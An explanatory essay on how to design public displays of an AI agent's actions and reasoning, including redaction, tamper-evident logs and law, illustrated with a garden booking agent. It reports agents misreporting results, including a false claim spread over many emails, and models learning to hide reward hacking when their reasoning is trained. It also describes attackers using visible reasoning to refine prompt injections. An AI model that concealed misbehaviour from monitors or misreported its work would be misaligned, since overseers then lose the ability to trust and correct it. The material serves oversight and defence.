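Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested three amounts of detail on 103 learners in an online course. The learners had graded their own essays, and other learners had graded them too. Software then adjusted those peer grades for harsh or careless grading. Each learner received the final grade with one of three explanations, chosen at random:

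- **Low detail:** a sentence saying that the grade came from their peers.
- **Medium detail:** a short paragraph saying that the software had adjusted the grade for bias and accuracy, and naming the statistical method.
- **High detail:** the same paragraph, plus each peer's original grade and how the software had adjusted it.

The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

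| Average trust score | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than the learner expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system significantly less than the others with low or high detail, but the two groups' scores were almost the same with medium detail. Averaged over all learners, the amount of detail made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42), so a study that did not account for expectations would have missed this pattern.

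The high-detail version added a different kind of information, the original peer grades, which Kizilcec suggests may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. Learners did report understanding the system less with high detail than with medium detail. But the study did not measure whether their trust was justified. If one peer had graded an essay unfairly, the original grades would have given its author good reason for doubt. An operator who chose the level of detail that produced the most trust might leave out such evidence.

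Outside viewers have no grade at stake, so they may care about an explanation only when the agent does something unexpected. That is a reason to put explanations beside surprising events, such as a refused booking, and to keep routine entries short.

### Progressive disclosure

A display can also let viewers decide how much they see. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied this with the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive a piece of writing is. One version showed only an overall gauge, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the score.

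Seventy-four people tried both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred that version and 37 preferred the other, and their trust in the two did not differ significantly. Thirteen people found the colours distracting, although workload ratings did not differ between the versions.

Both versions used the same model, which only added up scores for individual words, yet nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge thought that it took the context of their writing into account. The coloured words exposed mistakes that the plain gauge hid. For example, one person who had written about feeling "isolated" saw that the program treated the word as unimportant.

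In interviews with another 12 people, even correct details caused confusion. The program gave "I" a slightly negative score, which fits research linking the word to low mood, but participants thought it was an error. One participant clicked a button to reveal the coloured words, then tried to click it again for a fuller explanation.

Springer and Whittaker therefore recommended progressive disclosure, showing a short account first and further detail only on request. The first click might show a sentence about the method, the second a few influential words, and later clicks the remaining words and a description of the model. They did not test this design in these studies. In later work, they found that people were more likely to look at such information when they were forming an idea of how the system worked.

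Their idea that users might benefit from simple initial feedback that hides possible errors suits a public display badly, because outside viewers need to see errors. The garden's page could keep the calendar data behind a click, but it should show a failed booking at once.

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested progressive disclosure more directly. Thirty-two people read about the data behind a property recommendation tool, either as a summary or in detail, and either all at once or in stages, then wrote critiques of the tool. Those who read the detailed version in stages wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental effort as people who read summaries, though people still preferred the summaries. Detail presented all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary.

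This is only early support, since about eight people saw each version. The participants also had to write a critique, while a visitor to a public page has no such task and may never open the second layer. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) includes an observation that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". If people viewing an agent's display do the same, the first sentence matters more than anything behind the button.

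### What studies of agents add

Agents make the problem harder because a mistake may occur in one step out of dozens. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The existing display listed every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and missed errors. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

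The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

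The final study compared the existing display with a version that added a checklist linked to the full trace.

| | Existing display | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The checklist helped people find errors faster but hardly changed how many they found, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A public page that builds its checklist from an agent's report would have the same problem.

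Participants in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found that breaking the work into steps made it easier to check, but the explanations often left out why the agent had chosen one option over another. Longer explanations do not always help. Some participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found an agent's plans too detailed, and in the hiring experiment three lines of reasoning raised agreement no more than one line did.

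Recent work on agent interfaces mostly favours presenting detail in layers. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws three principles from this work: a display should start with an overview, let people trace individual steps, and show information selectively because reading takes effort. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which arranges a coding agent's work in levels, from the user's request down to single actions. These interfaces are for people who can redirect the agent, so they are only a rough guide to what strangers need from a public display.

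Operators should also be careful about guessing what the public wants. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people building prototype agents thought end users might want only the names of actions, but as builders they wanted more detail.

### Setting up the page

A page that runs for months should probably open with daily summaries. An entry such as "14 requests: 12 booked, 1 alternative offered, 1 failed" lets a visitor see that one request failed without reading all 14 tasks. Each number should link to its tasks, and each task to its steps, because a daily total can hide one very bad email.

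A display can show a summary above the original text, but not in place of it. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only a coding agent's final message and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, the model averaged 0.20, where 1 is a perfect score.

Live updates let viewers follow events, but anyone who arrives later misses them. Yocco (2026), in *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, therefore recommends a lasting record that people can consult when a result looks odd. Outside viewers need this record even more than users do, because they usually arrive after the event. A short delay before publishing would also let the software show each action with its result and give the operator time to remove private details.

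The page should mark what is missing, although this may make it look worse. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for AI predictions, people rated one kind of explanation as less detailed when the interface showed them what it could not support. The rating recovered when the interface directed them to information that answered their question. If the garden's operator withholds a search result, the page could show that it was withheld and link to any related public information.

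A display should also mark claims about results when the log contains no action that could have verified them, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest. For example, an entry might read, "The agent reported that all tests passed. The log contains no test run." A checklist also needs a "not found" mark, separate from "met" and "not met", as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final design.

Each text should carry its author's name, and a vague label may not be enough. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles with labels about the use of AI. One-line labels took more of their attention than detailed ones, possibly because readers wondered what the short labels meant. "AI-assisted" could cause the same uncertainty on an agent's page, while "A second model wrote this summary from the log, and no person checked it" leaves less to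 guess.

### Choosing which steps to show

Yocco (2026), in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, offers a method for choosing steps called the Decision Node Audit. Yocco is a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, and the method is practitioners' advice, without a controlled experiment to support it. It works roughly as follows:

1. Designers, engineers and subject experts draw every step the system takes.
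2. They mark the points where it chooses between options with no perfect match, instead of following a fixed rule.
3. They sort these choices by how much each one matters and whether anyone can reverse it.
4. They write a plain message for each choice that users should see.
5. They watch people use the system while thinking aloud, and note every question such as "Wait, why did it do that?"

One insurer's system logged more than 50 events for each accident claim. The team hid a routine server check but showed the comparison between the repair estimate and the car's market value, because that affected the customer's payout.

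Yocco's matrix matches the two criteria to types of display.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | A brief notice or log entry, as for renaming a file | A simple undo option, as for archiving an email |
| High impact | A notification and a record to review, as for sending a draft to a client | A request for permission first, as for deleting a server |

Two of these examples are questionable. An action with an undo option is reversible, and nobody can reliably take back a draft once a client has read it. An operator whose agent writes to strangers should treat every sent message as irreversible.

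Outside viewers cannot approve or undo anything, so on a public page designers can use the matrix only to choose how prominently to show each step. The garden's page might show sent emails and cancelled bookings in the first layer and leave calendar requests in the log. Sorting steps one at a time could still miss harm that builds up. In AI Village, Claude Opus 4.1's false claim about Heifer grew over dozens of emails, each of which might have looked unimportant alone.

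The audit also relies partly on finding confidence scores, such as a 90% match between two contract clauses. But a language model often makes a choice in ordinary text with no score, or doesn't mention the choice at all. The garden's team would do better to start with the actions that affect people and work backwards.

Yocco mainly aims to reassure users. He reports that the insurer's new messages restored confidence even though the wait was just as long. Messages like these could reassure people just as well if the analysis behind them were wrong.

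### Wording and icons

Two displays can contain the same facts and still give different impressions. The evidence for some wording choices is much better than for others.

| Choice | Basis for a decision |
|---|---|
| Emotional or procedural text | Tested with chatbots, which seemed warmer when their displayed thoughts were emotional |
| Confident or hedged text | Tested with written explanations, in which readers reported fewer errors when the wording was confident |
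| "Thinking" or "generating text" | Inference, because *Watching AI Think* compared a thinking pane with no pane and did not change the label |
| First or third person | Inference from studies that varied other things too |
| A brain icon or a plain list | Inference, because Göldi and Rietsche used the icon together with "I believe" wording |
| Green ticks | Partly tested, but only as one part of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist |

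Yocco recommends that status messages name an action, its object and any limits, as in "Scanning the prices on Lufthansa and United to find anything under $600". He suggests a conversational tone for minor tasks and precise, mechanical language for risky ones. This is advice too, and he tells designers to test their wording with users.

His formula works well for the action and the object, which the software can take from the log. Adding a purpose is riskier because the log can't support claims about the agent's reasons. "Calendar request sent" only reports an event, while "Checking the calendar to find the best time for her" also claims to explain why the agent did it.

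If the page can name the agent's action, a specific label such as "reading the calendar" is more useful than "thinking" or "generating text". When the model is only producing text, "generating text" is more cautious than "thinking" because it does not suggest a mind, though some viewers may find it too technical.

The operator can write headings and status messages in the third person and use plain icons for emails and calendar entries. The display should show the agent's own sentences, such as "I think Sunday is better", as the model wrote them and name the model as their author.

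### One event at four levels

The garden's page could present Dilys's request at four levels of detail. The software would generate the shortest one from the log:

> **Status line:** Reading the weekend calendar

A viewer learns from the line that the agent is running and what kind of request it last made, but not the problem or the result. The viewer might wrongly conclude that the agent is making progress.

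When the task is finished, the page could replace this line with a short account:

> **One-sentence account:** The agent offered a volunteer the polytunnel on Sunday at 10:00 because a school has booked it on Saturday morning.

The viewer now knows the result and one fact behind it. But the sentence suggests that no time on Saturday was possible, although the afternoon was free, and "because" presents the school's booking as the full reason. "The agent offered Sunday at 10:00. A school has booked Saturday morning" would avoid presenting the booking as the full reason, though many viewers would still infer that it was. They might also assume that the volunteer had accepted.

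An annotated list gives the steps and their authors:

> **Annotated step list**
>
> 1. A volunteer asked for the polytunnel on Saturday at 10:00. *(Volunteer's email)*
> 2. The calendar showed a school booking on Saturday from 9:00 to 12:00. Saturday afternoon and Sunday at 10:00 were free. *(Calendar software)*
> 3. The software loaded a private note about the volunteer. *(Written by the agent in an earlier session)*
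> 4. The agent gave the school's booking and the note as its reasons for choosing Sunday. *(Written by the agent; nobody has checked whether these reasons caused the choice)*
> 5. The agent sent a reply offering Sunday at 10:00, and the mail server accepted it. *(Activity log)*
> 6. The agent added the offer to its note. *(Activity log)*
>
> *Not known: whether the volunteer has accepted.*

This is the first level at which a viewer can see that the agent did not offer a free afternoon. The viewer might find the numbered steps reasonable and stop checking, as some participants did in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The private note could also lead to bad guesses, for instance that the volunteer had caused trouble.

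The full record contains the original texts. It appears here as the operator would see it, since a public version would have to leave out Dilys's name and health details.

| Time | Text | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded at the start | One group in the polytunnel at a time. Keep replies short. | The operator |
| 14:02:07 | Could I book the polytunnel for a seed-sowing session on Saturday at ten? | Dilys |
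| 14:02:08 | Saturday 9:00–12:00, primary school. Saturday afternoon free. Sunday 10:00 free. | The calendar software |
| 14:02:08 | Dilys. Hip operation in February. Afternoons are hard for her. | The model, in March |
| 14:02:12 | The school has Saturday morning. The afternoon is free, but the note says afternoons are hard for her. I'll offer Sunday at ten. | The model |
| 14:02:14 | Send email: "The polytunnel is taken on Saturday morning. Would Sunday at ten suit you?" | The model |
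| 14:02:15 | Message accepted for delivery. | The mail server |
| 14:02:15 | Add to note: "Offered Sunday 10:00, waiting to hear." | The model |
| 14:02:16 | Note saved. | The surrounding software |

Only this version shows that the note may be out of date. The agent wrote it in March, a month after the operation, and by May Dilys might be happy to come in the afternoon. The email doesn't mention that slot, so she has no chance to say so.

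A viewer could still mistake the note for a proven cause of the offer. They could also assume that the agent will have all of this text the next time Dilys writes, though the software may load only the note.

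## What should be withheld, and can outsiders still hold the operator to account?

The full record of Dilys's request includes her name, her operation and a school's timetable, so the garden can't publish it unchanged. But each deletion may also remove something outsiders need in order to check the agent or the people running it.

### Reasons to withhold text

Most of what the garden has to withhold is private information about people. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that as agents take over people's everyday activities, information about an agent becomes information about its users. They add that logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Logs can also contain personal data about bystanders such as Dilys, who had no reason to expect strangers to read about her hip.

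Removing her name would not be enough. Anyone who passed the polytunnel at ten on Sunday could see who had booked it and connect her with the note. If the page called her "Volunteer 12" for six months, regular readers would learn when she usually comes and when she is ill. The operator has to remove such details before publication, because readers may have copied the page by the time anyone complains.

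Passwords and access keys are an easier case, since no viewer needs them to understand the agent. Software can find keys with a fixed format, but it is much worse at spotting a secret in an ordinary sentence, such as "The padlock code is 4417" in an email to a visiting group. If that sentence appears on the display, the operator has to change the padlock code as well as delete the entry.

Harmful content can appear in an agent's reasoning even when its final answer is harmless. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), when the company first showed Claude's reasoning to users, the software encrypted passages with a high potential for harm, on subjects such as cyber attacks or dangerous weapons. The model could still use these passages, but users saw the message "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response". An operator who checked only an agent's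 outgoing emails would miss harmful passages in its reasoning.

The page can also help people manipulate the agent. Anthropic warned that attackers might use visible reasoning to find better ways around a model's safeguards. On a live page, someone could email the agent, read its reasoning about the email and try again with better wording. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that it blocked 88% of prompt injections against Claude when the model was using a computer. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is:

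**1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72, or 72%**

Current models will have different rates, and real attempts are not independent. But an attacker who can read the agent's reasoning should get better with practice. Publishing a day late would slow the attacker without removing anything from the record.

Hiding the agent's standing instructions gives weaker protection. Suppose they allow two groups in the polytunnel if the secretary asks by email. Publishing that rule would tell an attacker whom to impersonate, but the attacker could probably guess. It would be better for the software to verify who sent the email, and the operator could then publish the rule at little risk.

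### Marked and silent gaps

The garden could remove the private details from Dilys's record in two ways. Either way, it would call her "a volunteer" and leave the remaining entries unchanged.

| Entry | Marked gap | Silent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Saturday 9:00–12:00, [name of group withheld until Sunday]. Saturday afternoon free. Sunday 10:00 free. | Saturday 9:00–12:00, booked. Sunday 10:00 free. |
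| Note from March | [Private information about a person withheld: 10 words, written by the model] | No entry |
| Reasoning | [Name of group withheld] has Saturday morning. The afternoon is free, but [private information withheld]. I'll offer Sunday at ten. | Saturday morning is booked. I'll offer Sunday at ten. |

In the marked version, viewers can see that the agent passed over a free afternoon and gave a private reason, and they can ask the operator whether the reason was good. In the silent version, the other booking looks like the whole explanation, even though every sentence is true. A researcher studying silently edited traces might also blame the model for the operator's omissions.

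A marker can reveal too much. Anyone who saw Dilys on Sunday would know from "Health information withheld" that she had a medical problem, so the garden uses a vaguer category. The operator also has to remove a detail everywhere it appears. The school's name, for example, is in both the calendar and the reasoning. It can be restored after the weekend because the main risk is telling strangers where a class of children will be.

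Some people will have good reasons to see the missing text. Chan and colleagues suggest controlling how much detail the records contain and how many of them each party can read. The garden could publish redacted entries and let someone investigating a complaint read the originals for that case only. Dilys should be able to read whatever the agent has stored about her.

### Why developers hide raw reasoning

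Operators can publish only the reasoning that the model's developer gives them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it decided not to show users the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user.

Monitoring was another reason OpenAI gave for hiding the model's reasoning. Training the reasoning to follow company policy or please users might make it reveal less about what the model was doing, so OpenAI wanted to avoid such training. But without it, the reasoning could contain things that OpenAI did not want users to read. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer, and it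 showed users a summary written by a model.

The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other companies from training their models on OpenAI's reasoning.

Anthropic made the opposite choice in February 2025 and showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, expecting this to make answers easier to understand and check. Its researchers had also used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception, and they found the reasoning interesting to read. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had left the reasoning out of its usual training on how the model comes across to users, and it warned that the text could seem detached or contain half-formed and misleading thoughts. It called the feature a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to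 show the reasoning of later models.

By late 2026, Anthropic had stopped offering the raw text of its models' reasoning. According to its developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns that text, and developers get summaries written by a different model. OpenAI also offers only summaries for the models it hosts, and Google does the same for Gemini 2.5 and 3, according to *Gemini thinking*. Raw reasoning is still available from some other models. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a separate field that contains the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the raw reasoning of a model that operators can download and run themselves.

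| Model | Reasoning an operator can get | What arrives by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models, November 2026 | Summary | No reasoning text |
| Anthropic's Claude 5 and later models, November 2026 | Summary | No reasoning text |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, May 2026 | Summary | No reasoning text |
| DeepSeek's models in thinking mode, August 2026 | Chain of thought | Chain of thought |
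| OpenAI's gpt-oss, run by the operator | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning |

The stated reasons for withholding a model's full reasoning are now mostly to prevent misuse and copying. Anthropic writes that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". OpenAI deletes stored reasoning from a conversation that moves to another organisation or a less capable model. It describes this as a safeguard against distillation, or training one model to imitate another from its outputs.

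These policies can mislead people who compare agents on a public page. A DeepSeek agent might seem more hesitant than a Claude agent only because viewers see its false starts, while a summary leaves out Claude's. If a page shows no reasoning, the operator may just not have changed the default setting.

Operators also can't easily get around the restriction by telling an agent to include its reasoning in its replies. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse such requests, under a category called "reasoning extraction". Operators can still get the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls. These could serve as status lines, provided the page labels them as the model's own account.

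### When reasoning is trained to look good

During training, a program called a reward function scores a model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. If the program also scores the reasoning, the model can raise its score either by behaving better or by no longer writing about its bad behaviour.

OpenAI found evidence of the second outcome in research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Its models often stated their plans in their reasoning, for example by writing "Let's hack", and another model could detect this. But when the researchers applied strong training pressure to the reasoning itself, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs,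 so losing that information would make misbehavior harder to detect.

Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it, but took a long time to notice it. The exposure does not prove that these models learned to disguise their reasoning, but people watching an agent that runs on one of them cannot tell whether that model did.

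A public display could create a milder form of the same problem without any training. If viewers complain that the garden's agent sounds callous and the operator instructs it to think more kindly, its traces might become more pleasant while its decisions stay the same. The operator should therefore edit only the public copy of a trace, mark the edits and keep the original.

### What an audience changes

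Viewers who can contact an agent may cause the behaviour they came to watch. AI Village closed its chat to the public partly for this reason, and Binksmith writes that its agents often ignore the suggestions that still arrive by email. When an outside message reaches an agent's prompt, the display should show when it arrived, so viewers can tell a borrowed idea from the agent's own.

An agent might also behave differently if it knows it has an audience. It could learn about the public page from the operator's instructions or find it while browsing. Anthropic raised the possibility that models might hide certain thoughts if they learned during training that people would read them, though it called this much more speculative than its other concerns.

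OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* is somewhat reassuring. If models have trouble controlling their reasoning, an agent probably can't rewrite its whole train of thought just because it knows it has viewers. The paper is less reassuring about training, which could change how a model reasons.

An operator could test for an audience effect by giving two copies of an agent the same tasks and telling only one that the public will read its reasoning. Researchers would then compare what the two copies did and wrote. If the copy that expected readers took the same actions but mentioned fewer doubtful motives, publishing its reasoning would have made it less informative.

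People who write to an agent may change their behaviour too. If Dilys knew that the garden published its correspondence, she might not mention that afternoons are hard for her, even if the page removed her name. The agent might then offer her a time she could not manage.

An agent can make other people part of a public experiment by contacting them. In AI Village, an agent that wants to email a stranger or post on a website meant for people must first submit the recipient and the text to the team. The team approves the message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated this value or did not consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to someone who wrote first, or to contact AI systems outside the Village.

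This rule protects people in a way a display cannot, because viewers normally see an email only after the agent has sent it. But the emails people receive then reflect the team's judgement as well as the agents'. If the public record left out rejected requests, the agents would look more considerate than they were.

### Three measures for overseeing agents

Chan and colleagues propose three ways to give regulators, companies and sometimes the public more information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. They present these as options that need more research. A public display has something in common with each, but does not replace any of them.

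| Measure | Purpose | What a public display adds | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Tell others that an agent is involved, and possibly which one | A page describing the agent and its operator | Inform people who never see the page |
| Real-time monitoring | Detect problems as they happen so that someone can step in | More people who might notice a problem | Stop an action |
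| Activity logs | Help investigators find out what happened and who was responsible | A record that anyone can read | Give the public the private details |

An identifier works best when it accompanies everything the agent sends. The email to Dilys could end with a line that names the agent and its operator and links to the public record. Chan and colleagues also suggest attaching an "agent card", which might list the agent's underlying model, tools and goals, and the people responsible for it. A bank or website could refuse requests from agents whose cards did not meet its security standards.

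Real-time monitoring usually has to be automatic because agents act too quickly and in too many places for people to keep up. It suits clear rules, such as limits on spending or on sharing sensitive information. The garden's software could hold any outgoing email that mentioned someone's health until the secretary had read it. Monitoring can also work without stored logs, as when a chat service deletes an abusive message without keeping the conversation, so it may protect privacy better than a public display, which is meant to keep and share a record.

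Monitoring software can also combine information from many agents. One agent raising a price may be harmless, while hundreds raising prices together could be a sign of collusion. People watching a single agent's page could not see that pattern.

Chan and colleagues expect that some activity logs will need to be kept for a long time, because an agent's harmful effects may appear only after it has stopped running. They also suggest that the companies providing an agent's tools keep their own logs. Outsiders could then check an operator's claims against records that the operator didn't supply.

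### Making a record checkable

A page can look detailed even if its operator has removed every embarrassing entry. The garden could start making its record checkable by numbering all entries in order, including those it withholds. If entry 212 followed entry 210, readers would know to ask about 211.

The operator should also make later changes detectable. One standard method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

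**fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)**

Suppose the garden has published 500 entries and then quietly rewrites number 200. This changes the fingerprints of entries 200 to 500. A reader who saved the original fingerprint of entry 500 could recalculate the series and find that the new result didn't match. Somebody outside the operating team has to keep a copy of that fingerprint, because an operator who controlled every copy could replace them all.

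The same method works for withheld text. The garden could publish a fingerprint of Dilys's note combined with a long random number. An auditor who later received both the note and the number could confirm that nobody had altered the note. The random number prevents a curious neighbour from working out what the note says by trying phrases such as "hip operation" until one produces the right fingerprint.

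Fingerprints cannot reveal an email that never entered the log, or show that an entry was true when the operator published it. An auditor could look for missing emails by comparing the garden's log with the mail provider's.

Finally, people need to be able to download the record, as researchers can with the AI Village transcripts, in a form that software can search. The download should keep the entry numbers, authors and markers for withheld text, or it will be harder to check than the page.

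### Does seeing an agent give outsiders any power?

Even a perfect record may change nothing. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see inside a system can hold it accountable. They argue that transparency achieves little when no one has the power to act on what it reveals, because the people exposed may carry on as before. They add that transparency can harm vulnerable people, and that an organisation can hide important facts by releasing too much information. They recommend examining how people, institutions and technology work together, as well as the code.

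Their objection applies well to public displays. If the garden's agent keeps giving one group the best times, a viewer can see this and write to the operator, but the operator can ignore the message. The page also shows little about the operator's decisions, such as which tools to give the agent or who should handle complaints.

The best reason to think outsiders can still hold the operator to account is that published transcripts, such as those from AI Village, allow independent study. Binksmith offers to republish good work by outside researchers. A researcher who finds a pattern of false claims can publish it without the team's permission. This gives outsiders more influence than watching a live page, because the operator has to respond to evidence rather than impressions.

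That influence still depends on the operator caring about its reputation. Sage decides what to release and whether to act on what researchers find. An operator could give outsiders more than that by naming a person responsible for the agent, publishing complaints with the operator's responses, and giving an independent body access to the withheld text and the authority to pause the agent. Improving the page cannot replace these human commitments.

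### What the law requires

The law currently requires much less than these displays already show. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU has allowed some systems already on the market extra time to comply with its rule on marking content. Its main requirements are:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
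- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people into categories by their biometric data, must inform the people concerned.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

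Each requirement has exceptions, such as for some uses by the police. People must receive the information clearly, no later than when they first encounter the system or its content. If the garden were in the EU, Dilys would have to be told that an AI system was answering her email. Someone who only read the public page would not be interacting with the agent, so the first requirement would do little for them.

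Article 50 does not require anyone to publish an agent's memory, reasoning or activations. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring, later provisions require automatic logs and give some affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. These rights belong to the person affected by the decision, and an organisation can generally meet them with an explanation, without disclosing a reasoning trace.

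No law elsewhere appears to require operators to show the public an agent's internal state. An operator who publishes reasoning or activation readings does so voluntarily and can usually stop at any time. But data protection law may require the garden to keep Dilys's note off the page.
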